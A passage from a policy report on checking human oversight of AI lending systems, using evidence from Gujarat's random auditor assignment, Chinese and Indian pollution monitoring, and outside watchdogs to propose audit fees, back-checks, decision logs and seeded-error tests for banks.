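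The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made the cuts in pollution, and many of them probably remained over the limit. This fits how the board punished plants. Closure warnings and orders to cut off utilities made up more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but under 10% of its actions against plants less than 1.5 times over.

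With accurate audit reports, the board could identify the extreme violators it was willing to punish. The extra inspections mostly reached ordinary violators, which may be why they did not work and the better audits did.

About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in a typical year, and the researchers suspect that especially dirty plants were among them. An AI regulator that received honest audits from 70% of banks should probably start its own inspections with the other 30%.

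### What Gujarat kept

The experiment does not show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the new system got all the parts together. The study was too small to test them separately.

Pay for accuracy and surprise back-checks may each have made auditors' reports more accurate. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when pay for accuracy began, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors working under the old system also became more accurate after a surprise back-check at one of their plants.

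Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A higher fee without back-checks lets auditors keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. Back-checks are weaker if plants can still choose the most lenient auditor. Assigning auditors at random won't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

The fixed fee was 21,000 rupees (about US$420) more than plants usually paid. The researchers estimate that the higher fee, back-checks and pollution equipment together cost around US$1,300 per plant, and that the reduction in pollution was worth US$7,300. They call these figures tentative because the value of cleaner air and water is uncertain and they counted only some of the plants' clean-up costs.

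The board's leadership approved a version of the reform in 2012, but the reform also needed the High Court's consent, which came in 2015. Software then began assigning auditors at random across the state. 3ie, which had supported the study, found in 2019 that board officials read the audit reports but still had nobody repeating the measurements on site. No official explained why, though 3ie suggests money, staffing or the influence of existing auditors could be responsible. Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes but kept self-certification.

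In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) took up part of the design nationally in its Environment Audit Rules.

| Part of the reform | Experiment, 2009–2010 | Gujarat from 2015 | India's 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random | Random | Random, but companies can also assign audits |
| Payment | Fixed fee from a central fund | Fixed fee, paid by industry | Left to later guidelines |
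| Back-checks | 20% of readings | None on site as of 2019 | An agency monitors auditors, by a method the rules leave open |
| Pay for accuracy | Second year only | Not among the approved changes | Left to later guidelines |

Gujarat therefore adopted the parts that software could handle and left out the part that lets the board check whether its auditors are lying. The experiment can't show how well random assignment and fixed fees work without that check.

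The national rules also have a puzzling gap. Rule 13 requires random assignment, but rule 3 lets auditors take work "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company. Perhaps the drafters intended this for voluntary audits. But if a company could use such a report to satisfy a regulator, it could go back to choosing a lenient auditor. The rules ban auditors from having family or financial ties to the companies they audit and from auditing their own consulting work, but these bans don't remove an auditor's wish to be hired again the next year.

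### The same design for a bank

The idea that Gujarat's reform would also work for human oversight of AI is an inference. It assumes that banks and their auditors respond to money much as textile plants and their auditors did, and that someone can measure oversight twice and compare the results.

Random assignment should transfer easily to AI audits. The regulator needs a register of deployers, a list of approved auditors and a program that matches them. An auditor may need longer to understand a bank's lending process than to sample a chimney, so changing auditors every year could waste time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know the client takes a lot of work. For example, a bank might keep an auditor for three years and then be assigned another at random, with no power to extend the contract or end it early.

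An auditor the bank didn't choose will also need a legal right to enter the building, see the files and question staff. India's rules grant rights of entry and access for audits that the government assigns.

Paying auditors centrally can also carry over to AI oversight. The bank can still bear the cost by paying a levy into a fund, as long as it can't withhold money from an auditor it dislikes. If an authority wants 200 audits of human oversight a year, each taking 12 staff days, plus 40 back-checks of eight days each, the total at US$250 a day is US$680,000. That is about US$280 for each of the 2,400 deployers in the earlier example. A levy based on the number of people a system affects would charge large banks more and small lenders almost nothing.

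*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades the independence of AI auditors and places most third-party algorithmic audits today below the top grade because the audited company pays for them. The top grade requires someone else to appoint and pay the auditor and to guarantee access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers companies that build the most advanced models, recommends moving away from direct payment by the audited company before the industry grows much further. It also proposes public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to audited companies, and a waiting period before staff move between auditor and client.

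The fixed fee has to cover the work an audit requires. If testing a bank's loan officers takes 12 days and auditors charge for only two, the regulator can conclude that many of them aren't doing the tests. To find this out, it only has to require banks to disclose what they pay auditors.

Paying auditors for accuracy is consistent with the rule in *Frontier AI Auditing* that payment shouldn't depend on an audit's results. In Gujarat, the bonus depended on whether the auditor's reading matched the back-check, so an auditor gained nothing by passing or failing a plant. A bank's auditor could earn a bonus in the same way if there is a number to check the auditor's finding against.

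### Measuring a loan officer twice

The number would be the share of planted errors that the bank's loan officers catch in a seeded-error test. A second tester, perhaps from a university, repeats the auditor's test within a couple of weeks, before the staff, software or workload has time to change much. The second test uses different errors of the same kinds and difficulty.

If the auditor invented the result, or told the bank which files to watch for, the second test should expose it. The auditor should keep the score from the bank until the second test is over, so that the officers don't learn from their mistakes before then. Both testers should spread the errors over several ordinary weeks without announcing the dates. In Gujarat, plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution equipment just for that day.

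Two honestly run tests will still give different results. If officers catch 20% of errors and each test plants 50, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 16 percentage points. An auditor who reports 60% when the back-check finds 20% needs to explain the gap, but one who reports 30% may just have been unlucky.

The regulator can judge an auditor more reliably on its average over many banks. If an auditor does 50 audits a year and the regulator back-checks ten of them, chance alone should usually produce an average gap of no more than about five points, so an auditor that regularly adds ten points to its clients' scores would stand out. Bonuses should depend on this average, because one or two back-checks would mostly reflect luck.

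Some other facts about oversight can also be measured twice. A second person can recalculate the median review time from the original log, or another credit specialist can re-examine the same overrides. These back-checks cost less, but they show whether the auditor read the records honestly, not whether the officers catch errors.

A short-staffed regulator may be tempted to have AI do the second test. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* warns that an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it checks is likely to share its blind spots. The same would apply to an auditor and a back-checker who use the same AI tool. Suppose each misses 20% of problems. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 4% of problems. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 12%, and at a correlation of 1 the second check adds nothing.

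### Who would do the audits

In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms were working there, more of them wanted to join the new system than it could use, and engineering colleges were available to do the back-checks. AI regulators in middle-income countries will start with far fewer auditors to assign and far fewer institutions able to check their work.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years. Under their strictest definition, there were ten to fifteen. They found no fully published audit of such a system in Southeast Asia, sub-Saharan Africa or the Caribbean. By comparison, researchers had documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Most auditors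 are also based outside these regions. A British government study in 2024 identified 524 firms selling AI assurance (testing, auditing and related services) in the United Kingdom, 84 of them specialists.

Auditors have probably carried out more audits than have been published. Eticas, the organisation behind the paper, did three full audits of systems in Latin America, but only one became public. It examined Robot Laura, software that predicts which hospital patients in Brazil are getting worse. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned that audit and published it in 2021.

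One of the unpublished audits examined a system that scores 3.9 million children for risk in a Latin American country the paper doesn't name. Its developers reported a score of 0.94 on a measure of how well it ranked children by risk. But at the threshold for raising an alert, it identified only 73% of the children who later entered a programme that separated them from their families. A caseworker who took 0.94 to mean that the system was 94% accurate might ignore a child it hadn't flagged. People supervising the system needed to know that it missed 27% of these children. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never released the report.

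Development banks, aid agencies and a UN programme funded all of Eticas's work described in the paper, whereas Gujarat's plants paid for their own audits. No law required any of Eticas's work. Stopping companies from paying their auditors therefore isn't enough, because an institution that funded a system, or a ministry that runs it, may also want to keep a bad report private. A central fund for AI audits should come with a duty to publish at least the main results. India's environmental rules, by contrast, treat an auditor's unauthorised disclosure of confidential project information as misconduct. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency could weaken the auditors' credibility.

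Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the main obstacle to auditing is a lack of money rather than skill, because auditors appear once someone pays for audits. Their organisation, Eticas, has worked with small teams and modest budgets, including on 13 lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. They have an interest in this argument, since Eticas does audits and Galdon Clavell is president of an international auditors' association. They also admit that their audits are cheap partly because they have done several hundred. A new firm in Accra would take longer and miss more.

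Gujarat's history partly supports them. The court's order created demand for environmental audits, and dozens of firms began supplying them, but many of those firms invented readings. A state that requires AI audits before it can check the auditors may likewise get plenty of auditors but little useful information.

The audits would not need many people. At 12 staff days each, 200 audits would take 2,400 days, or 12 people working 200 days a year. The 40 back-checks would need fewer than two more. Most of these people would prepare realistic loan files, read logs, interview officers and do some basic statistics, without having to examine a model's internals. Bank examiners, accountants and survey researchers could learn this work. Universities could do the back-checks, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Some local experience already exists. A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires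 has audited a system that predicts adolescent pregnancy, and a Chilean university group has assessed more than a dozen public-sector models.

With only three or four firms, random assignment would offer less protection. Each bank could get to know every possible auditor, and a firm that audits a bank this year might hope to sell it consulting next year. The limits on other services would matter more, and so would back-checkers from outside the industry.

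A regulator short of auditors might also accept a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Galdon Clavell and Magaard note that it covers an organisation's procedures and documents, not how its systems behave. The standard therefore has the same weakness as an oversight checklist.

### Assessment bodies in Vietnam and the EU

It was unclear in May 2026 who could certify high-risk systems in Vietnam, as VCI Legal noted. The lack of published audits in Southeast Asia suggests that local auditing experience is limited. Where outside assessment is optional, as it is for lending systems, a provider that wants a certificate can look for a lenient assessor, as Gujarat's plants could.

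The EU has more potential auditors, because private bodies there already assess medical devices and other products. They still need a separate designation for AI, and Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are late in appointing the authorities that grant it. The postponement of the high-risk rules gives them more time. But the EU hasn't solved the payment problem either, because where the AI Act requires an outside assessment, the provider generally chooses and pays the assessor.

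Neither Vietnam's certifiers nor Europe's would routinely test a bank's loan officers, so a state that wants that check has to set it up. Vietnam could do so without many new staff, because its authorities already have the power to require an independent assessment of a high-risk system. They could use that power on a few large lenders, choose the assessor themselves and pay the assessor from a levy. This would be easier to do now than later, because Vietnam doesn't yet have an established group of auditors who depend on banks for income and would oppose the change.

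## What automatic monitoring and logs can replace

An honest auditor who tests a bank for 12 days still doesn't see what it does during the rest of the year. Pollution regulators have the same problem with site visits, so many require factories to install continuous emissions monitors. An instrument in the chimney measures the gas or dust flowing past, and a computer sends the readings to the regulator.

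Automatic monitoring gives a regulator with few staff far more information than inspections do. At Gujarat's old rate of about 1.2 visits a year, with a half-hour sample of chimney gas each time, inspectors would measure a plant's emissions for about 36 minutes a year. A monitor that reports hourly produces 8,760 readings in the same period. The nearest equivalent in a bank would be a log of every recommendation the software makes and what the loan officer does with it.

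### When China automated its air monitors

Local environmental bureaus in China used to collect readings from official air-quality stations in cities and pass them to the central government, which didn't validate them. The bureaus' bosses wanted promotion, which depended partly on clean air. From 2012 the government connected the stations to a system that sends readings to Beijing in real time and raises an alert when neighbouring stations disagree.

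*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared reported pollution just before and just after 654 stations in 123 cities switched to automatic monitoring. Reported PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres wide) jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after the switch. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, so the air itself hadn't suddenly got worse, and the stations kept the same PM10 instruments. Automation mainly took away officials' chance to leave out dirty hours or write down a lower number.

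Many cities had apparently reported honestly, since only 33 of the 74 with enough data to judge separately had a statistically significant jump. But under-reporting was more common in poorer and more polluted cities, where regulators most need accurate data.

For an AI authority, this is a good reason to collect the original log instead of a bank's monthly summary of it. But the log may not stay accurate. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) recounts that after automation, some local officials sprayed water near the sensors, and officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government therefore handed nearly 1,500 stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid itself.

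The cities then became more likely to buy other things from their own monitoring firms. The chance that a city had given its firm such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After these contracts, reported pollution fell but satellite readings didn't. Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion undid 65–130% of the reform's improvement in the cities involved. Those cities also punished fewer polluters within 15 kilometres of a station.

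This problem could also affect Gujarat's reform of auditors' pay, since a company that doesn't pay an auditor for the audit can still reward the auditor in other ways. If a software firm keeps a bank's oversight log, the regulator should ask what else the firm sells to the bank.

### Cleaner rivers, but only upstream

A river monitoring station can detect only pollution from upstream. Around 2003, China began linking local officials' promotions to the readings, so officials had a strong reason to clean up factories just upstream of a station but little reason to clean up those just downstream.

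He, Wang and Zhang's *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* compares firms just upstream and just downstream of 161 water-quality monitoring stations between 2000 and 2007. Polluting firms upstream emitted 52–57% less chemical oxygen demand, a general measure of organic pollution, than those downstream. They were also at least 24% less productive, mostly because they had bought treatment equipment that added nothing to their output. The productivity gap appeared only after 2003 and extended only about five kilometres upstream, since pollution from farther away mostly disperses before it reaches the station.

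So the monitoring caused a real clean-up in the places it covered. The productivity gap was larger at automatic stations, whose readings officials couldn't easily falsify, and small where the city's leader was too old for promotion. Officials seem to have put more pressure on factories when the readings those factories affected were harder to fake. *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity*, a 2018 set of slides by the same researchers (He, Wang and Zhang), cites a city's internal order from December 2017 to shut a list of polluting firms temporarily and tie their reopening to the readings at three stations.

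Chen, Kahn and colleagues found in *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China* that officials had little reason to deal with more harmful pollutants because the government's target for the Yangtze covered chemical oxygen demand instead.

A bank could respond to a log in the same way. If the log covered only loans above a certain size, the bank might assign its best officers to those files and let the others handle the small ones with little review. The regulator would see a real improvement in the logged loans and could easily assume that oversight had improved for all loans.

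### Checking the power stations from space

In July 2014 China cut its sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal power stations from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places, and to 50 in the most polluted and populous regions. The government required the stations to post hourly readings online from monitors in their chimneys.

Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, collected readings from 256 plants in four provinces and compared some of them with satellite data. Satellites pick up sulphur dioxide from every source in an area, so they limited the comparison to 35 plants that each accounted for at least half of the generating capacity within 35 kilometres.

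| Region | New limit (mg/m³) | Fall in the plants' own readings | Fall in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most places | 200 | 28% (33 log points) | 19% (21 log points) |
| Strictest regions | 50 | 40% (51 log points) | None |

The companies' reports and the satellite data both showed a substantial fall where the new limit was fairly easy to meet. The companies reported an even bigger fall where the limit was hard to meet, but the satellite data didn't confirm it.

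The second row depends on few plants, probably fewer than ten, and the satellite's margin of error would allow a real fall of up to about 17%, still well short of what the companies reported. The plants may have falsified data or moved production to dirtier boilers without monitors. Karplus and colleagues also found that plants in the strict regions often reported much better compliance after gaps in their data, which averaged 19 days. But many plants there openly reported breaking the limit, so cheating was far from universal.

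The penalty for falsifying data had historically been lower than the one for exceeding the limit, so a manager who couldn't meet the limit was better off falsifying the data, even if certain to be caught. An AI law should penalize a bank more for a false or altered log than for an honest record of poor review.

### Monitors with money attached

The best evidence on making monitors work comes from Surat, in Gujarat. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment there with a market in permits to emit particulate matter, which the researchers set up with the state pollution board. The board made 318 large coal-burning plants install monitors. The researchers then randomly assigned 162 of the plants to the market and left the other 156 under the old rules, with ordinary inspections and limits.

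An earlier randomised trial found that installing monitors alone didn't change emissions, because the law allowed penalties only on the basis of samples that an official had taken in person. The board could use a monitor's readings to decide where to send an inspector, but not to fine anyone.

In the market, the readings determined what a plant owed:

- Each permit covered one kilogram of particulates. Plants got 80% of the permits free, and the board offered the other 20% for sale.
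- Plants could trade permits during each period of four to six weeks.
- Before the market began, each plant had to pay a deposit, which was 200,000 rupees for most of them.
- A plant that ended a period short of permits lost 200 rupees of its deposit for each missing kilogram and had to top the deposit up again.
- If a plant's monitor stopped reporting, the board filled the gap with an assumed emission figure, which got harsher as more data went missing.

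Two plants had too few permits to cover their emissions in the first period. One had emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for 1,456, and hadn't paid its deposit. The board ordered it to close. The plant then paid the deposit and a penalty of 652,000 rupees (3,260 kilograms at 200 rupees each), more than ten times what the permits would have cost, and reopened after two weeks.

After that, plants held enough permits in 99% of cases. Before the market, only 66% of plants had met the old concentration limits, but holding permits and meeting those limits are different obligations, so the randomised comparison is more informative. Plants in the market emitted 20–30% less than plants outside it, and the researchers estimate that the market cut the cost of a given level of emissions by 11%.

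The study can't separate the effect of automatic fines from that of trading or of the total limit on emissions, which the board cut from 280 to 170 tons a month once it saw how cheaply plants could comply. The emissions data also came from the plants' own monitors, and plants in the market had more reason to tamper with them. The system still needed human judgment. When plants reopened after the Covid lockdown, the rule for missing data assigned high emissions to some that had been closed, and the board gave them extra permits to offset this. Without that correction, 37 plants would have broken the rules in that period.

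The market also took years to build. The researchers proposed emissions markets in 2010, India had no technical standard for the monitors until 2013, and the market opened in 2019. Gujarat has since started setting up a second market in Ahmedabad, according to SciDev.Net's *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*.

These studies suggest that monitoring changes behaviour when a bad reading has consequences for the people responsible and they can't easily alter it. They ignore bad readings that have no consequences, and some alter the ones that do if they can. If the monitor covers only part of the problem, they tend to fix that part. Applying this to AI oversight is an inference that depends on whether a bank's log can record anything as closely tied to good review as dust is to pollution.

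### What the loan officer's log should contain

Existing AI laws require some logging, but they don't necessarily require a record of the reviewer. The EU's AI Act, in the amended version set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. It specifically requires the log to identify the people who checked a result only for remote biometric identification. In Vietnam, providers of high-risk systems must keep logs, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*. If an officer's click takes a lending system out of the high-risk class, that duty may no longer apply.

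A more useful rule would make deployers send a short record of each decision. Each record would include a file number in place of the applicant's name, the software's version and recommendation, a code for the officer, the times she opened and closed the file, and her decision. The bank would add a line if anyone later reversed that decision. The regulator would hold the list of seeded errors, so that the bank couldn't tell from its log which files were tests.

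A bank could game every part of this.

| Log entry | How a bank could game it | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Each output | Process some files outside the logged system | The credit bureau's count of the bank's enquiries |
| Reviewer's decision | Let a script or a colleague click under the officer's name | Attendance records and interviews |
| Time spent | Lock the "confirm" button for a few minutes | Paid working hours |
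| Overrides | Give officers a quota | An outside specialist's review of the files |
| Later reversals | Discourage appeals, or treat them as new applications | Ombudsman and court records |
| Results on seeded errors | Spot the invented applicants and warn officers | A second test with new errors |

Working hours limit how much review an officer could have done, but nothing in the log can show that she did it. Suppose the regulator says that a proper review takes fifteen minutes, and the bank locks the button for that long. An officer can open several files at once and let the timers run. If she handles 200 files in an eight-hour day, her log will show 50 hours of review, so adding up the hours exposes the trick. But if the bank sets the timer at 2.4 minutes, the log will show exactly eight hours, which is plausible even if she spends the day looking at her phone.

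The regulator can also look for suspicious patterns. In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) found that about half of the Chinese cities they studied had reported dubious PM10 levels, based on a break in the data at the cut-off for an official "blue-sky day". Review times clustered just above a legal minimum would be a similar sign. A timer that enforces the minimum could produce the same cluster without any misreporting, so the pattern would only be a reason to ask questions.

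Overrides made to fill a quota are harder to detect. An officer can choose applicants close to the cut-off, where a specialist would accept either decision. Her overrides would look reasonable but would correct hardly any errors. Attaching a fine or a target to override rates would therefore be a mistake.

The regulator could sensibly automate penalties only for missing entries, as in Surat. Suppose again that skipping real review saves a bank US$60,000 a year, or US$240 per working day. The regulator can see every missing day without sending an inspector, so a charge of more than US$240 per missing day would remove the gain from hiding that day's entries. The bank could pay a deposit in advance, and an official would need the authority to excuse days lost to a real power cut.

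To stop later editing, the bank could send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code calculated from the file. If anyone changes an entry afterwards, the code no longer matches. This costs almost nothing and keeps customers' data at the bank until an inspector needs it. But the regulator can't tell from the code whether the entries were true when the bank made them, because a log containing a fake click also produces a valid code.

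### Finding a satellite for a bank

The satellite was useful in China because power stations could not interfere with it, even though it was much less precise than a monitor in the chimney. A lending regulator likewise needs a source of data that lenders cannot interfere with.

Tax or social insurance records may come closest to an automatic test of whether human reviewers catch errors. Suppose a bank's software scores 50,000 applications a year and the tax office has income records for 20,000 of the applicants. A computer can compare the income the software used with the official figure and pick out extreme mismatches, such as a missing zero. If 0.5% of the matched files contain such an error, the regulator can count how many of those 100 errors the bank's officers corrected. Because the errors occur in real applications, the bank can't tell which files will serve as the test.

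This comparison would work badly where many people don't report cash income to the tax office. A mismatch can also mean that the applicant lied to one of the two agencies, so someone has to check the documents before blaming the software. The comparison cannot detect unfair scoring based on accurate facts. It also requires a law that lets the agencies match the records and strictly limits what else they do with them.

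Seeded errors can cover some of those gaps, provided the invented applicants look real. If a bank checks each applicant with a credit bureau and the bureau has no record of the fake ones, officers will soon learn to spot them, so the regulator would need the bureau to create test records. Where neither source is available, the regulator could compare banks that use the same software on similar customers. If officers at one bank correct ten times as many income errors as officers at another, the difference warrants investigation, though the comparison won't reveal a problem if all the banks are equally careless.

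### What the regulator still has to do

Logs would replace some visits and make others much more productive. If each of the 2,400 deployers in the earlier example sent 50,000 records a year, the authority would receive 120 million. An ordinary computer can store and count that many, so the main limit would be the number of people available to follow up on the results.

Suppose 480 of the deployers have nominal oversight. A set of simple checks flags 60% of those, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,920. The authority gets 384 alerts, of which 288 are correct. At half a day per alert, one analyst would need 192 days, or about a year, to work through them. If the authority then makes 90 of its 120 visits to flagged deployers and the rest at random, it would reach on average about 74 deployers with nominal oversight, compared with 24 if it made every visit at random.

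These figures are invented, and results would get worse as deployers learned which patterns trigger an alert. If the checks caught only 20% of cases of nominal oversight, half of the alerts would be false and the authority would find about 51 cases, still twice as many as with random visits alone. The added cost would be an analyst and someone to maintain the database.

Regulators may find it harder to get legal access to companies' information than to get staff. Vietnam's AI law requires companies to hand over logs, subject to secrecy laws. Rajah & Tann Asia notes that providers of medium-risk systems must explain how the systems work but don't have to disclose source code, detailed algorithms, parameters or trade secrets.

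An oversight log needs none of those things. A provider could still reasonably object that someone with enough scores and applicants' details could build a copy of its model. The regulator can mostly avoid this risk by collecting only the recommendation, the officer's decision and the times, and looking at applicants' details only at the bank. The law should say that trade secrecy doesn't cover these records, or the first bank to receive a request will probably challenge it in court.

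The law also has to let the regulator use the log as evidence. For years, India's monitors produced readings that couldn't support a penalty, and an AI authority could also end up with expensive records it can't use. After an alert, the regulator should be able to demand an explanation from the bank within, say, two weeks, then run a seeded-error test, and suspend the system if the bank refuses. A bad pattern in the log shouldn't lead straight to a fine for nominal oversight, because an honest bank with easy cases and good software may produce a log much like a careless bank's.

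### Letting AI read the logs

Most of this work, such as adding up hours and counting missing days, needs only a few lines of ordinary code, which the authority can explain to a judge. AI tools could help more with the written parts of the record, such as the reasons officers give for overrides. An office of twelve people won't read 40,000 explanations, but a language model could identify a bank where hundreds of officers' explanations are the same sentence reworded. However, banks could also use a language model to write more varied explanations.

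Machine learning can also estimate what honest data would have looked like. Greenstone, He and colleagues trained a neural network on readings taken after automation, together with satellite and weather data, and used it to correct the cities' earlier reports. The corrected average for PM10 before automation was 29% higher than the reported one. An AI authority could try something similar with logs from banks whose officers did well on seeded-error tests, and look for banks whose logs don't fit. But the researchers already had plenty of reliable readings to train on, while a new authority would have to run those tests first to find reliable logs.

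If the authority uses such a tool, its own officials become the reviewers. An analyst who gets a weekly ranked list of suspicious banks may stop looking at those near the bottom, for the same reasons that a loan officer stops opening files. The authority should test her as it tests the banks, by adding logs with known problems to the data and counting how many she and the tool catch. The random visits would show what both miss at real banks.

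Dependence on the supplier is another problem. The company that sells the authority its tool may also sell lending software to the banks, and would then have a commercial interest in what the tool flags. It could also raise its prices or change the model without warning, after the authority has let its data analysts go. Running a model on the authority's own computers would reduce this dependence and keep the banks' records in the country, but somebody would have to maintain it. The authority should at least keep the simple checks running and employ someone who can read a log without help, so that it can still decide which banks to visit if the tool stops working.

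## What outside watchdogs add, and what is lost without them

An authority may know from its logs which banks to visit and still not visit them, because it lacks the staff or doesn't want to annoy a minister. Outside watchdogs can give the authority information it doesn't have and embarrass it if it doesn't act. They are people or bodies with no contract with the company, such as journalists, campaign groups, unions, prosecutors and the people a system affects.

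Political scientists call regular official checking a "police patrol" and enforcement set off by complaints a "fire alarm". McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, used these terms to explain how the US Congress supervises government agencies. They argued that Congress was still doing its job when it waited for complaints, because it had set up procedures that let outsiders notice and report problems, which took far less effort than patrolling.

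The same arrangement is attractive to a regulator with a dozen officials, but it works only if outsiders can notice the violation and officials then respond.

### Sending the candy to a laboratory

In two Vietnamese cases from 2025, outsiders noticed problems that inspectors had missed. In March, the TikTok user S.T.A.C sent a laboratory some "Kera vegetable candy", whose sellers claimed that one piece equalled a plate of vegetables. VietNamNet reported that a piece contained 0.017 grams of fibre. In the other case, a customer had a laboratory test capsules promoted by the influencer Ngan 98, and they contained sibutramine, a banned substance that can cause heart and blood pressure problems.

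Both products fell under the self-declaration rules that had let the fake milk through. VietNamNet columnist Dao Tuan wrote that violators often pay fines of just a few thousand dollars. But the columnist opposed a return to official approval before sale, arguing that it would slow honest companies down without fixing the inspections.

These cases don't show how many bad products nobody tested. Online attention probably helped expose both, and a bad supplement with no famous promoter could stay on sale for years, so complaints can't replace random visits.

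### Why a careless reviewer is harder to expose

Outsiders have a harder time detecting poor human oversight of AI than unsafe food or pollution. Anyone who buys a bag of candy can have it tested, people living near a factory can see its smoke, and a doctor who treats several poisoned children may look for a common cause. A refused loan applicant has only a letter, which looks the same whether an officer spent fifteen minutes on the file or forty seconds. She may not know that the bank used AI, and she has no easy way to find other applicants the bank wrongly refused.

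Bauer (2026) writes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that an AI system's output does not show whether people are able to oversee it. Outsiders can see only procedure, such as a named supervisor and a training record, which Bauer considers a poor proxy for that ability.

Even a well-organised campaign group would struggle to tell how carefully a bank's officers check its software's recommendations. Suppose the software recommends refusing 15,000 applicants a year, 1,000 of them wrongly. Officers who catch 80% of those errors leave 200 wrong refusals, while officers who catch 20% leave 800. If the group persuaded 100 randomly chosen refused applicants to share their complete files, it would find on average about one wrong refusal in the first case and five in the second.

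Finding five wouldn't show whether the review was careless or the software was bad, though. A bank with much worse software, which wrongly recommended 4,000 refusals, would also end up with 800 wrongful refusals if its officers caught 80% of the errors. The group sees only the errors that officers missed, because applicants whose cases the officers corrected got their loans and have nothing to complain about. It would need the software's original recommendations to tell the two explanations apart.

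In practice the group wouldn't get a random sample either. Angry and well-educated applicants are more likely to come forward, and they may not be the ones the software treats worst.

Bank employees are therefore best placed to expose nominal oversight. A loan officer knows how many files she handles in a day and what happened the last time she disagreed with the software. Whether she tells anyone depends on who will listen and what she risks by speaking up.

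### Enlisting unions, campaigners and insiders

Braithwaite's working paper *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics* (2005, published as a journal article in 2006) set out how a weak state could use such people. He started from the "regulatory pyramid", which he had developed with Ian Ayres. A regulator begins with persuasion at the base and moves up to penalties only if persuasion fails. At the top, it can remove a company's licence. Most companies settle near the base because they believe the regulator will move up if it has to.

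A poor state often can't escalate to severe penalties, since these take lawyers, evidence and political support. Braithwaite suggested that it bring in more partners instead. It would rely on self-regulation first. If that failed, it would enlist partners such as a campaign group and a professional body, and then add others, such as an industry association, an international organisation or a foreign regulator. He pointed out that global accounting firms already did more to police corporate fraud in developing economies than local regulators did.

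Weak groups can also enlist strong ones. A local union whose members' rights are under attack might turn to the labour ministry, then to an international union federation, the labour attaché at the US embassy and a consumer campaign abroad.

Braithwaite also proposed paying insiders. Under the US False Claims Act, a whistleblower who sues a company for defrauding the government must first offer the case to the Department of Justice. If the department takes the case and wins, the whistleblower gets 15–25% of the money recovered. If the department declines, the whistleblower can continue alone and get 30% if the case succeeds. Such cases recovered over US$12 billion between 1986 and 2003, and most of the whistleblowers were middle or senior managers at the companies they accused.

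Campaign groups, unions and courts tend to be weak in the same countries as regulators. Braithwaite conceded that developing countries have fewer such groups, with less money, and that inefficient or corrupt courts might not cope with a surge of whistleblower cases. But he argued that these groups were growing fastest in developing countries, though his figures for that came from a 1995 report, and that international groups could step in where local ones were missing. Some cases would also settle before they reached a court.

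His reply works better for countries like Brazil and India, which have uneven regulators but active courts and campaigners to enlist, than for states where the press, unions and courts are all weak. Outside expertise on AI is also scarce almost everywhere in these regions, judging by the tiny number of published audits.

Braithwaite didn't write about AI, so applying the proposal to human oversight is an inference, and it depends on whether the partners can see the problem. Bank employees' unions look like the most promising partner. A target of two hundred files a day is a working-conditions problem as well as a sign of nominal oversight, so a union has its own reason to collect the figures. A union may be less keen on seeded-error tests if managers could use the results to dismiss its members.

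Bounties look less promising. If a bank pays a fine of US$50,000, a bounty of a quarter would be US$12,500, and few loan officers would give up a career in banking for that. American whistleblowers can earn far more because fraud against the government often involves large sums. Bounties also have a bad history. England relied on informers in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries and paid them half the penalty, until abusive prosecutions discredited the practice.

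### A public complaint and a private one

After someone notices a violation, officials still have to act on it. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment that Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues ran across China with three environmental groups (*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, 2024).

The experiment covered 24,620 plants that produced more than three-quarters of the country's industrial emissions. Their monitors sent hourly readings to regulators, who had to publish them. Yet more than a third of the plants broke an emissions limit at least once in 2019. Local regulators could see the violations but faced pressure from local politicians to protect production and jobs.

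Between May and December 2020, the researchers checked every day for plants that had exceeded a limit. What happened next depended on the group to which they had randomly assigned the plant:

- For about a seventh of the plants, they did nothing.
- For about five-sevenths, a volunteer complained privately, by messaging the local regulator, using the official website or hotline, or phoning the plant.
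- For the remaining seventh, a volunteer posted the complaint on Weibo, a social media platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the regulator.

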